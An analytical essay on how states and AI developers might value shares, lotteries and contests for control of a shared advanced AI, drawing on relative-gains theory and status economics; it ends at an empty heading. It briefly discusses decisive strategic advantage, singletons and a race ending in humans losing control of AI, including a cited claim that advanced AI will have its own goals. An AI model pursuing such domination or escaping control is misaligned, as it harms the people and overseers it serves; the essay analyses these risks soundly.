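# Positional and winner-take-all preferences of states and AI developers toward advanced AI

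## Shares, lotteries, contests and the wish to be first

A party with positional preferences cares how it ranks against others, apart from how much it has. Economists have studied these preferences mostly in people who compare houses and salaries, but the idea is also relevant to the governments and companies developing advanced artificial intelligence, which often talk about leads, races and winning. Such talk does not establish that any of them values rank for its own sake. One that does will turn down some bargains that a rival who wants resources would accept.

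Two principals of about equal strength might each be able to build an AI far more capable than any today. A principal is a party whose goals an AI serves, here a state or an AI developer. The two could agree to build one shared AI that serves them both and guarantees each a share, meaning a fraction of the control over the AI or of what it produces. If the shares are equal, the principals have parity. They could instead agree to a lottery, a random draw that gives one of them sole control and leaves the other in subordination, with no control at all. Or they could race or fight for sole control without an agreement, which is a contest.

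A lottery and a contest can both leave one party in sole control and the other subordinate, but in a contest the parties also spend money, hurry, and perhaps go to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race may push both sides to skimp on safety until humans lose control of the technology, in which case neither rival wins.

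The parties to a lottery also set its odds by agreement, whereas the odds in a contest depend on who is stronger. Theorists describe this dependence with a contest function. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses one in a two-player model. If neither side races, the front-runner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. The chance is one half with no lead and about 73% with a lead as large as σ. As σ approaches zero, even the smallest lead makes winning almost certain. Racing while the other side holds back further raises a side's chance of winning.

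### What half is worth

Expected utility is the standard tool for comparing a sure thing with a gamble. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good the party finds it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The party picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the whole of what the AI can yield comes to 100 units of resources. Parity gives each principal 50 for certain. A fair draw gives 100 or nothing, which also averages 50. The choice therefore depends on how the party's utility grows as its units grow:

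| Attitude to risk | Utility of x units | 50 units for certain | Fair draw for 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | √x | 7.1 | 5 | the share |
| Neutral | x | 50 | 50 | indifferent |
| Seeking | x² | 2,500 | 5,000 | the draw |

Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row. The risk-averse party would accept as little as 25 certain units in place of the draw, while the risk-seeking party would want about 71. The neutral party has linear returns, meaning it values each additional unit equally.

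If the two parties instead fight at even odds, and the fight destroys 20 of the 100 units, the risk-neutral party expects 40 and would rather share. The risk-seeking party values the fight at half of 80², or 3,200, so it prefers the fight to an equal split but prefers the lottery to both.

Anyone who trades a half share for a fair lottery over the whole is betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which describes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, says that people are wary of such bets. Bostrom thinks that much of what holds humans back from them would not restrain an artificial system. It is less clear whether a cabinet or a company board is as cautious as a person with savings.

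The shape of the curve shows what a party would choose, but not why. A party might value half the resources at much less than half the value of the whole because its plans need nearly all of them to work at all. It might also do so because an equal rival makes its own share less valuable to it, and only this second reason involves rank.

### Positional goods

Goods that lose value when a rival has just as much are called "positional goods", a term the economist Fred Hirsch coined in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His son Donald Hirsch explains in *Note Biografiche* that the supply of material goods can grow without any fixed limit as productivity rises, while positional goods are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or get worse as more people use them. Routledge, the book's publisher, gives a Rembrandt as an example of a positional good and flushing toilets as an example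 of a material one. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Fred Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

The medieval Tuscan town of San Gimignano had about eighty towers. Vatiero notes in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods* that families built them to display power and wealth, not to live in. A town can add towers as long as it has stone and land, but only one tower can be the tallest.

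Later writers have used Hirsch's term "positional" in another sense that is easy to confuse with his. For Hirsch, positional competition is competition for a higher place in a hierarchy, in which one side's gains are the other side's losses. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, contrasts this with the definition that the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift popularised in 2006, under which a good is positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. She gives the example of two politicians competing to lead their party. The leader's post is positional in Hirsch's sense because there is only one. A university degree is positional in the newer sense because it helps a candidate less once the opponent has a better one, even though the number of degrees isn't fixed.

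Both senses apply to AI. Only one state or developer can be the first to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, just as only one person can hold a single post. The strength of one's AI is more like the degree, because its worth as a weapon or a product may fall when a rival's AI improves, even if the AI itself hasn't changed. But much of what AI might bring is hardly positional. A new medicine cures a patient in one country just as well if patients abroad have it too. Donald Hirsch says something similar of education, which helps some people get ahead of others and also makes whole economies more productive. A shared AI could greatly increase the material benefits for both principals, but only one of them could be first.

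Drissen also objects to the common use of "zero-sum" for such competitions, since the term strictly means that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. She prefers "win-lose", which means that one party can do better only if another does worse, but the amounts need not match. That term suits an AI race, where the costs of competing may exceed what the winner gains. Hirsch illustrated this kind of waste with a crowd: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better."

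### Decisive strategic advantage

Rank in AI might matter for more than pride if being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other things large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination of the world. In the blog series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale traces the phrase to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) had already described the kind of world order that such a lead could produce, a singleton, in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

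A decisive strategic advantage is hard to obtain. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

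The usual account of how AI could produce such a lead involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which do the same in turn. If that took hours or weeks, the first project to start could end up far ahead of the others. If it takes months or years, as pimpale expects of systems like today's language models, several projects may go through it at the same time and none may get far ahead.

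There are other reasons for doubt. New weapons need physical experiments and have to work with existing forces, as pimpale notes, and a victim may still be able to retaliate with a few nuclear missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues themselves think nobody can predict the effect with much confidence, which seems right.

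pimpale's closest historical case is the early Cold War, when, on this account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers and others urged a preventive strike before the gap closed. President Eisenhower balked at the likely number of dead, and the idea got no further than a strategy exercise. Partly for that reason, pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder would plausibly be willing to use it. This is sensible for forecasting, but it makes a decisive advantage depend on the holder's wishes as well as on technology.

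The definition allows more than one holder to share the advantage. According to pimpale, an enforceable treaty that set up one international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that broke away, would give the advantage to the leading members together. The project would dominate every outsider, but its members could still have parity with one another.

### Prize, belief and preference

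Rendall and colleagues quote a September 2026 newspaper report in which President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A statement like that could describe how the world is, how the speaker believes it is, or what he wants, which are separate things.

With a winner-take-all prize, the winner gets nearly everything, whatever the parties prefer. The first superintelligence is such a prize if it confers a decisive strategic advantage. A party may believe that a prize is winner-take-all and be wrong. A winner-take-all preference is a positional preference in which nearly all the value lies in being first, so that a close second is hardly better than last. A government with a milder positional preference might mind every step it is behind a rival but still see some value in second place.

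Any of these can occur without the others. In the labour-market contests that Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed, employers fix the prizes in advance and award them by rank, so the winner's margin does not affect their pay. A worker who tries hard to win such a contest may care only about the money. Julius Caesar is an example of the reverse. According to Plutarch, he passed a poor village and said he would rather be first there than second in Rome, although he knew he would have far less in the village. Beliefs can also affect behaviour when there is no real prize. Rendall and colleagues warn that unfounded fears of a disarming first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

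Formal models can hide the difference between fearing the loss of everything and minding defeat. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a player who wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a player who loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and lies between 0 and 1. At W = 1 the loser's payoff is zero. These payoffs are not quantities of territory or money, so a W near 1 could mean that the winner seizes everything, or that the loser keeps almost everything but cannot bear to have lost. Both kinds of player would make the same choices in the model. In reality, news that superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power ought to calm the player who feared losing everything, but would do little for the one who minds defeat itself.

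Believing that status is zero-sum may also strengthen the wish to be first. Across ten studies with 3,372 participants, Andrews-Fearon and Davidai (2022), in *Is Status a Zero-Sum Game?*, found that when people see a social hierarchy as zero-sum, they become keener on dominance (gaining rank through fear and intimidation) but not on prestige (gaining it through respect). The studies concern how people pursue rank more than how much they want it, and the participants were individuals thinking about social standing, so the findings are weak evidence about how a defence ministry would behave.

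### A lead as a means and a lead as an end

Even someone who clearly wants to be ahead may want it for the sake of something else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues against one such view, that a coalition of democracies should develop superintelligence first, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and use its lead to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian states with the same technology. A company may want a lead because customers pay most for the best product, or because it expects to steer the technology more responsibly than its competitors would. *The Manhattan Trap* also notes that a state can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so a wish to lead, whatever the reason for it, does not settle how far to go.

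*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a state racing to superintelligence probably has some end state in mind, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage with which it could in effect take over the world. The paper rejects that strategy, in part because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. Even world domination can be a means to an end, since a government might want it to avoid ever being invaded again.

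A positional preference in the strict sense is a desire for rank as an end in itself. The natural test is to offer a party what it says the lead is for, without the lead, such as guaranteed profits for a company, or reliable protection and an equal say over a shared AI for a state. If the party still insists on being first, that suggests a positional preference. The test is hard to run in practice, because a party that refuses may just doubt that the other side will keep its word.

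Security is the hardest case to classify. Economists usually treat national defence as a public good, one that all citizens enjoy together, but Vatiero, following the economist Ugo Pagano, notes that one nation's security can be its rival's insecurity. Between rivals, security is then a positional good, because its value depends on how much each has relative to the other. This resembles what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. A state in this dilemma may firmly reject parity for the sake of its safety, even if it has no interest in being first.

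## How valuing relative power differs from linear returns

A principal that wants ever more resources can look much like one that wants to outrank its rival, since both seek the largest share they can get. Their preferences differ when the total grows, or when the rival loses something that nobody else gains. Simple formulas can express this difference, and they are easiest to follow when every outcome is certain.

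### Three ways to value a share

Let R be the total resources a shared AI yields and s the share that goes to one principal. Under linear returns, the principal's utility is u = R·s, so a 30% share of 100 units is worth 30. The formula does not include the rival's payoff.

In the 1980s many theorists of international cooperation assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco attacked this assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). One of those theorists, Arthur Stein, had conceded that it "is very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest". Linear returns are a special case of this outlook, since a party that ignores its rival's payoff can still value its second million less than its first.

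Grieco is a realist, one of the school that explains world politics by the lack of any government above states to protect them from one another. He thought that such states care about gaps. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, restates his utility function as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the party's own payoff, W is the rival's, and k is the relative-gains weight, or how much the party minds each unit by which the rival is ahead. With k = 0 only the party's own payoff counts. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies, though how high it is for real states is a question of evidence.

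A party with a pure-share preference cares only about its share, s, so it values 30% of 100 units as much as 30% of a million. This preference fits some kinds of power better than wealth. For example, a principal with 30% of the votes on the board that directs a shared AI still has 30% after the AI becomes a thousand times more productive.

The three preferences give different values to the same outcomes. In this example the total is 100 units, the party's share is 30%, and k is 1:

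| Outcome | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Linear returns | Grieco's function | Pure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% share | 30 | 70 | 30 | −10 | 0.30 |
| The total doubles | 60 | 140 | 60 | −20 | 0.30 |
| 20 of the rival's units vanish | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.375 |
| An equal split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Mutual ruin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Under Grieco's function, a party with k = 1 that has 30 units and trails its rival by 40 has a utility of −10. If the total doubles, the rival's lead doubles too, and the party's utility falls to −20. The party would therefore prefer no growth, even though growth gives it twice as many units.

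If the rival loses 20 units, the linear party's utility doesn't change, but at k = 1 the utility of the party that values relative power rises from −10 to 10. In general, each extra unit of its own adds 1 + k to that party's utility, and each extra unit for the rival subtracts k. At k = 1, it would give up as many as 10 of its own units to have the rival's 20 destroyed, while the linear party would give up none. Giving up 10 would leave it with 20 units against the rival's 50, which returns its utility to −10.

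The linear party can still do harm. It wants more without limit, so it would take the 20 units for itself if it could get away with it. An observer therefore learns little about a party's motive from seeing it seize a rival's resources. If a party gives up some of its own resources to destroy a rival's resources that it could not use, that is better evidence that it cares about the gap between them, unless it feared what the rival would do with those resources.

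Bargaining over a fixed R doesn't distinguish the two parties either. When R is 100, the linear party's utility is 100s and the other's is 300s − 100. Both rise with s, so both parties seek the largest share they can get. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes this a general objection to the debate that Grieco began. It argues that any good important enough for states to militarize is divisible, and that dividing it can only produce relative gains, because a better deal for one state is a worse deal for the other. This is true of its example, two states dividing a dollar. But a shared AI may change the total being divided, and how a party values that change depends on whether it cares about the gap between its payoff and the other party's.

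### The smallest share worth having

Suppose that having no deal is worth 0 to a party with Grieco's preferences. The party's payoff from a deal is sR and the rival's is (1 − s)R, so the gap between them is (1 − 2s)R. Putting these into the function gives

U = R·(s − k(1 − 2s)) = R·(s(1 + 2k) − k)

The party gains from the deal when this is above zero, which happens when s exceeds

s* = k/(1 + 2k)

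The break-even share is 25% for k = 0.5, a third for k = 1, about 45% for k = 5 and just under 48% for k = 10. It never reaches one half, because k is always less than half of 1 + 2k. An equal deal is worth R/2 however large k is, because there is no gap between the parties' shares. The break-even share doesn't depend on R, so a more productive AI won't make a deal worthwhile for a party that gets less than that share.

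The Open University's *Relative gains*, part of a course on China and the United States, describes states that care only about whether they gain more than the other party. These states are the limiting case of Grieco's function as k grows without limit, and they would reject any share of the gains below one half.

Grieco also wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it believes its partners will gain more from it, even if it would gain a great deal itself. Lieshout points out that Grieco's function does not always match this rule. If a state expects to gain 25 units and its partner to gain 60, and k is 0.7, then U = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should join, whereas under the verbal rule it should refuse. (Its share of the total is 29.4%, just above the break-even share of 29.2% for that k.) Lieshout considers the mismatch a defect in the function. It seems at least as reasonable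 to keep the function and treat the verbal rule as the extreme case, since the function allows for a state that resents a rival's lead but joins anyway.

Lieshout's more damaging objection is that Grieco's rule ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state that an enemy would otherwise destroy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. A state content with the status quo may decline a deal that would benefit it more than its partner.

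The break-even share has the same weakness, because it assumes that having no deal is worth 0. That may be far from true in a race with a clear front-runner. Suppose the leader would get 40 units and the laggard 20 without a deal, while a shared AI would yield 100. An equal split would give the leader 10 more units, so with linear returns it would accept. With k = 1, it values its position without a deal at 60 (its 40 units plus its 20-unit lead) and the equal split at only 50, so it refuses. Any leader with k above 0.5 would do the same. So the result that an equal split is acceptable at any k applies only to rivals who start level.

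The front-runner can still do better with a deal. The shared AI yields 40 units more than the two would have had separately. If they split the extra 40 evenly, they end up with 60 and 40. The lead is still 20 units and each side has 20 more than before, so each prefers the deal whatever its k. This works only if they can divide the gains that finely and trust each other to keep to the division. If they can, caring about the gap affects the terms of a deal but needn't prevent one.

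Parties that care only about their share of the total are harder to satisfy. The leader would have had two thirds without a deal, so it would refuse 60%, and the laggard would refuse anything under a third. The only split both would accept is two thirds to one third, which neither prefers to having no deal.

### What the formula leaves out about survival

With k = 1, mutual ruin is worth 0 and the 30% share is worth −10, so the party would rather both sides had nothing. This is awkward for a realist, because a ruined state has no security to protect. Lieshout restates the central tenet of realism as the claim that states try to survive in a world without a government, and Grieco thought that states watch the gap because their security depends on it.

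The problem is that the function ignores what the parties had before the arrangement, so zero represents both walking away and being wiped out. Suppose each side already has 100 units. The 30% deal gives the party with k = 1 a total of 130 and the other party 170, an outcome the first party values at 90. It values walking away at 100 and ruin at 0. The party therefore rejects the deal but strongly prefers it to ruin, which is far more plausible.

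Even with existing wealth counted, the deal's value falls below zero again once k passes 3.25, and ruin looks better. Anyone who doubts that a government would ever choose ruin over 30% has to value survival separately from resources. This matters for AI because a race may end with neither rival in control of the technology, which counts as a draw under the bare formula.

### Being behind and being ahead

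Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", whose fundamental goal in any relationship is to prevent others from gaining on them. His function implies more aggressive preferences, because it rewards a party for leading as much as it penalises the party for trailing. At k = 1, a 70 to 30 split in a party's favour is worth 110 to it.

Behavioural economists use a more flexible formula, described on the textbook page *Distribution*, in which the weight a party gives to the other's payoff depends on whether it is behind or ahead. Its utility is σW + (1 − σ)V when it is behind and ρW + (1 − ρ)V when it is ahead. Grieco's function is the case in which σ and ρ both equal −k. According to *Distribution*, most people give more weight to the other person's welfare when they are ahead (ρ > σ), and σ can be negative.

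A truly defensive party would have a negative σ and a ρ of zero. If σ is −1, it values a 30% share at −10, the same as Grieco's function with k = 1, and it also needs at least a third of the total if having no deal is worth 0. But it values a 70–30 split in its favour at 70, whereas Grieco's function gives 110. Once ahead, it also has no wish to destroy anything its rival has, while a party with Grieco's preferences would still give up some of its own payoff to widen its lead.

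The defensive party is therefore much more satisfied with parity. Moving from an equal split to 70–30 would be worth 20 to it and 60 to the other party. In *An Exploratory Foray into the Inclination to Cooperate*, Stark and Kosiorowski (2026) model people of roughly this defensive kind, who dislike relative deprivation and may cooperate despite the stress of cooperating. Their work is preliminary and concerns individuals. How long a government would be content with an equal share depends a good deal on whether it resembles these people or comes closer to Grieco's function.

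### More than two parties

All this arithmetic assumes two parties. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), the political scientist Duncan Snidal accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors. But he found that it matters much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

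A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, describes Snidal's model as one in which two states cooperate while others remain outside. The presence of outsiders can make an unequal deal worthwhile for the smaller partner. Suppose, as a simple extension of Grieco's function, that a party compares itself with the average of its rivals, and that two parties strike the 30–70 deal while everyone else gets nothing. With no outsiders and k = 1, the smaller partner's utility is −10. With one outsider, its rivals average 35 units and its utility is 30 − 5 = 25. With nine outsiders, they average 7 and its utility is 53, because it is still 40 units behind its partner but 30 ahead of everyone else. The share it needs to break even is 33% with no outsiders, 20% with one and under 5% with nine.

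Outsiders also make it worse for a party to refuse a deal. If there are three parties and the other two make a 100-unit deal without it, the party has nothing while its rivals average 50. Its utility is then −50, which makes 30% look attractive by comparison.

The result depends on how the party compares itself with others. If it considers only its strongest rival, the outsiders no longer count and the result is again −10. This comparison suits a party that wants to be first better than one that worries about its general standing.

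In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that the assumptions in Snidal's model let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with another proof, without the assumptions Grieco disliked, that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows.

Mosher (2003) made a different criticism in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute ones. By that measure, a state with 100 units that gains 10 does worse than a state with 20 units that gains 5. He added that new states now appear mostly when old ones break up, as the Soviet Union did, so a larger number of states also means smaller ones. With these assumptions, he found that relative-gains concerns can continue to inhibit cooperation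 under many conditions. Comparing percentages also matters for a front-runner. If a leader with 40 units and a rival with 20 split 40 extra units evenly, the leader stays 20 units ahead, but its advantage falls from 2:1 to 3:2.

According to the CORDIS summary, which draws on its proposer's master's dissertation, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods among many actors when states care about both relative and absolute gains. The summary gives no proof, but an example makes the claim plausible. Suppose two AI developers each spend 10 units on safety work and every developer in the industry gets 15 units of benefit, so the two net 5 each. If they are the only developers, there is no gap between them and both are better off. If nine others contribute nothing and still get the benefit, each cooperating developer has 5 units against an average of 14 for its rivals, and at k = 1 its utility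 is −4.

Having many states therefore eases concern about relative gains most when cooperators can keep the benefits to themselves, as they might with the output of a shared AI, and least when everybody benefits, as with restraint that lowers a common risk. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still shape how states cooperate if only a few of them dominate world politics. If two states are far ahead of all others in AI and each compares itself mainly with the other, the two-party calculation applies.

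### Whether growth softens the conflict

Advanced AI might increase total resources so much that rivals stop caring how they divide them. The engineer Eric Drexler makes a similar case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to futures that a wide range of actors would strongly prefer to the present, with almost nobody worse off.

Drexler starts with two actors who divide a fixed total, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to grab 90%. If it grows a thousandfold, he argues, the difference between 50% and 90% looks relatively small from the actors' current position. Getting a substantial share then matters more than getting a larger one, especially since trying to grab more could provoke a conflict that destroys everything.

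The numbers depend on how value grows with resources. Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling is worth the same. Measured in powers of ten, an actor that keeps half of all resources while the total grows a thousandfold gains 3.00, and one whose share also rises to 90% gains 3.26. The extra 0.26 is small next to 3.00, but growth does not shrink it, because on a logarithmic scale going from 50% to 90% is always worth 0.26. Drexler concedes this in a note. He argues instead that people would be far keener to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall, and that the actors in effect face one decision about the whole expansion. Both points seem reasonable for people but less certain for states, which may face a long series of smaller decisions.

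The argument does not work for a party with linear returns. Moving from a 50% share to 90% would bring it 0.4 times the old total before the growth and 400 times the old total afterwards, so the growth gives it more reason to grab a larger share.

Drexler is more cautious about positional goods. He says that vastly greater resources can reduce the pull of relative status "to some degree", because everyone could then have a high standard of living despite large differences in wealth. He thinks the value that some place on power over others "remains problematic" and is tied to the security worries of unequal actors.

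Grieco's function does not support even the modest claim that growth softens the conflict. With k = 1, a thousandfold increase in the total takes the value of a 30% share from −10 to −10,000. Growth of any size also makes no difference to a party that cares only about its share. Growth can soften the conflict if the penalty for being behind does not grow with the total. Suppose that coming second hurts a party's pride by a fixed 100 units. Then 30% of 100 units is worth −70 to it, and 30% of 1,000 units is worth 200, so it will accept a 30% share if the total is large enough.

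Wounded pride may well be like that, but military weakness probably isn't, since a rival with 70% of a vast economy can build far more weapons. Drexler believes that defence could be stable even when resources are very unequal, but much of his case depends on details that he leaves outside the scope of his article. Control is harder still, because it doesn't grow with output. Once both sides have all the goods they can use, they may have only rank and control left to quarrel about.

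### Whether a contest for status is zero-sum

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and the philosophy of AI, has remarked that competition for status need not be zero-sum, because on some philosophical theories observers differ in "measure", roughly how much of reality their experience makes up. This could happen, for example, if computers ran many more simulations of one person than of another. Suppose the winner of a contest gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If the winner has a measure of 2 and the loser a measure of 1, the weighted total is 20 − 10 = 10. If they swap places, it is 10 − 20 = −10. Dai thinks this could be another reason to sometimes indulge one's desire for status.

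One reply to Dai imagines that Alice steals Bob's pie and justifies it by saying that she is probably more real than he is, because she is Alice. The critic doubts that two people who interact, and so belong to one joint process, could differ in measure at all. Even if they could, the weighting would change only the total that an outsider might calculate. Bob would still have no pie, and a state would still mind coming second in AI.

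Status may also not be zero-sum because rivals can measure it differently. Two governments could each believe they were ahead if one ranked countries by their military AI and the other by how widely their industries used AI. This is no longer possible if both take being first to mean having sole control.

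## When being first matters, why a lottery can beat a share

If two rivals both take being first to mean sole control, they cannot both be first, but they could agree to draw lots for sole control. A party can care a great deal about rank and still have no reason to prefer this lottery to an equal share.

A party with Grieco's preferences and k = 1 values a guaranteed 30% share of 100 units at −10. It places the same value on a 30% chance of sole control. If it wins, it has 100 units and a 100-unit lead, worth 200 in all. If it loses, it has nothing and trails by 100, worth −100. The lottery's expected utility is 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100 = −10.

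Grieco's function gives this result for any k because it is linear in the party's share. A guaranteed share s is worth the same as a lottery with a chance s of sole control. A high k makes a party bargain harder over a small share but does not make it prefer risk. A party that cares only about its share of the total is also indifferent between the two options. A party prefers one to the other only if its utility is nonlinear in its share, with either a smooth curve or a threshold.

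### The value of parity

One number is enough to describe the bend when the choice is between equal shares and a lottery. Set the utility of sole control at 1 and of subordination at 0. This is allowed because a party's choices between gambles stay the same if one adds a constant to all its utilities or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Parity then has a value v on the scale:

v = (parity − subordination) / (sole control − subordination)

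Each name on the right stands for the original utility of that outcome. A lottery that gives the party a chance p of sole control is worth p on the new scale, so the party prefers the lottery to equal shares when p is above v. For example, it prefers an even lottery when v is below 0.5.

This makes v the chance of winning at which the party would be indifferent between the lottery and parity. A party with v = 0.8 would turn down any lottery that gave it less than an 80% chance of winning. A party with v = 0.3 would give up parity for a lottery it would probably lose, as long as its chance of winning was better than 30%. If two parties both have v = 0.3, an even lottery gives each of them an expected value of 0.5 instead of 0.3. If both have v = 0.8, the same lottery leaves each of them 0.3 worse off in expectation.

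The table gives v for seven kinds of party. The total is 100 units, and k is 1 wherever a party minds a gap.

| What the party cares about | Sole control | Parity | Subordination | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units, with linear returns | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Units and any gap (Grieco's function) | 200 | 50 | −100 | 0.5 |
| Its share only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Units, and minds being behind | 100 | 50 | −100 | 0.75 |
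| Units, and enjoys being ahead | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Having at least 60 units | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Having at least 20 units | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A party that minds being behind and a party that enjoys being ahead can feel equally strongly about a gap, yet they make opposite choices. The difference between them grows as k rises. At k = 5, v is 0.92 for the first party, which sees a tie as avoiding a loss, and 0.08 for the second, which sees it as failing to win. A winner-take-all preference is an extreme case of the second attitude, with v close to 0.

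If states are the "defensive positionalists" Grieco described, and his formula is wrong to add utility for being ahead, they should prefer an equal share to an even lottery, and this preference should be strongest among the states most worried about their rank.

A threshold can also favour either a lottery or a share. A principal whose plans need 60 of the 100 units gets nothing from parity, while one that needs only 20 to be safe gets all it wants. States might face a threshold because, as Rendall and colleagues write, a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn relations between states from anarchy, in which no authority stands above them, into a hierarchy. Suppose a government values the top of that hierarchy at 100, parity at only 30 because the old rivalry would go on, and subordination at 0. Its v is then 0.3, and it would rather draw lots. But losing to a rival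 that can rule everyone is presumably much worse than coming second is today. If the government values subordination at −100 instead, v rises to 130/200, or 0.65, and it would rather share. The prospect of hierarchy makes both winning and losing matter more, so it doesn't by itself favour a lottery.

### When rivals value parity differently

Two rivals may have different values of v. Suppose state A has v = 0.3 and state B has v = 0.8, so A prefers an even lottery to parity and B prefers parity to an even lottery. They could agree on a draw in which parity is one of the possible results, such as a 70% chance of parity and a 30% chance that A takes sole control. A values this draw at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51 and B values it at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56, so both prefer it to an even lottery.

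| Deal | Value to A (v = 0.3) | Value to B (v = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity for certain | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Even lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% parity, 30% A wins | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Two-thirds parity, one-third A wins | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The mixed deal works because each state gets more of what it especially values. A gives up some chance of sole control but no longer risks subordination. B has no chance of sole control and bears all the risk of subordination, but that risk falls from 50% to 30%, and B usually gets the parity it wants.

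A deal that gives parity with a probability between 62.5% and about 71.4%, and otherwise a win for A, is better for both states than the even lottery. Below that range B would prefer the lottery, and above it A would. For other pairs of states, a deal of this kind can beat the even lottery for both only if their two values of parity add up to more than 1. Here the values are 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, which add up to 1.1. If B's value were 0.6, the sum would be 0.9, and some lottery would be better than parity for both states. For example, a lottery with a 35% chance for A and 65% for B would be worth 0.35 to A and 0.65 to B, while parity would be worth 0.3 and 0.6.

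B would prefer certain parity to the mixed deal, so it has reason to accept the deal only if the even lottery is the likely alternative. Each side also has a motive to misstate its v. If A claimed that parity was worth only 0.21 to it, it could reject 70% parity and hold out for 63%. B would still barely prefer that deal to the even lottery, since it would be worth 0.504 to B, and the deal's true value to A would rise to about 0.56. If A claimed a value below 0.2, no mixed deal would appear to suit both sides, and they would miss the gain.

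### How status can create a taste for gambling

So far we have simply assigned each party a value of v. Economists have tried to explain why people who are cautious about money might still want to gamble over their position, that is, why v might be low.

Pryor, in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective*, describes two puzzles: why people who would not bet on heads or tails play lotteries, and why people who gamble also buy insurance. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained both with a utility curve on which extra wealth is worth less and less at low levels, more and more over a middle range, then less and less again. A person near the bottom of the middle range would insure against a large loss and also buy a ticket for a large win.

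They explained the middle range with two social classes. Within either class, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, but a gain that lifts someone from the lower class to the upper is worth far more than its cash value. A state that sees itself as a second-rank power might value becoming the leading power in the same way.

According to *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012), critics objected that Friedman and Savage had made up the shape of their utility curve to fit the facts. The curve also depended only on a person's own wealth, so as a whole society grew richer, its members would move along the curve and their attitudes to risk would change, even if their relative positions stayed the same.

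Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, replaced the fixed curve with a concern for rank. Each person values wealth, with diminishing returns, and also the fraction of people who are poorer than they are. Suppose someone with 50 units can bet 10 of them on a fair coin flip, in a society where 30% of people have between 50 and 60 units and only 10% have between 40 and 50. If they win, they pass 30% of the population, and if they lose, only 10% pass them. The bet leaves their average wealth the same but raises their average rank by ten percentage points, so they take it if they care enough about rank.

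In the simplest version, which Robson's 1990 draft sets out, a person's utility is u(w) + aN, where w is wealth, N is the fraction of people with less wealth and a is the weight on rank. Its curvature is u″(w) + a·f′(w), where f(w) measures how many people have about that much wealth. The first term is negative because of diminishing returns. The second is positive where f rises with wealth, and if it outweighs the first, the person wants to gamble. Where most people have middling wealth and few are very rich or very poor, this happens only below the peak of the distribution, among people who could overtake the crowd by winning.

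### Drawing lots for status and goods together

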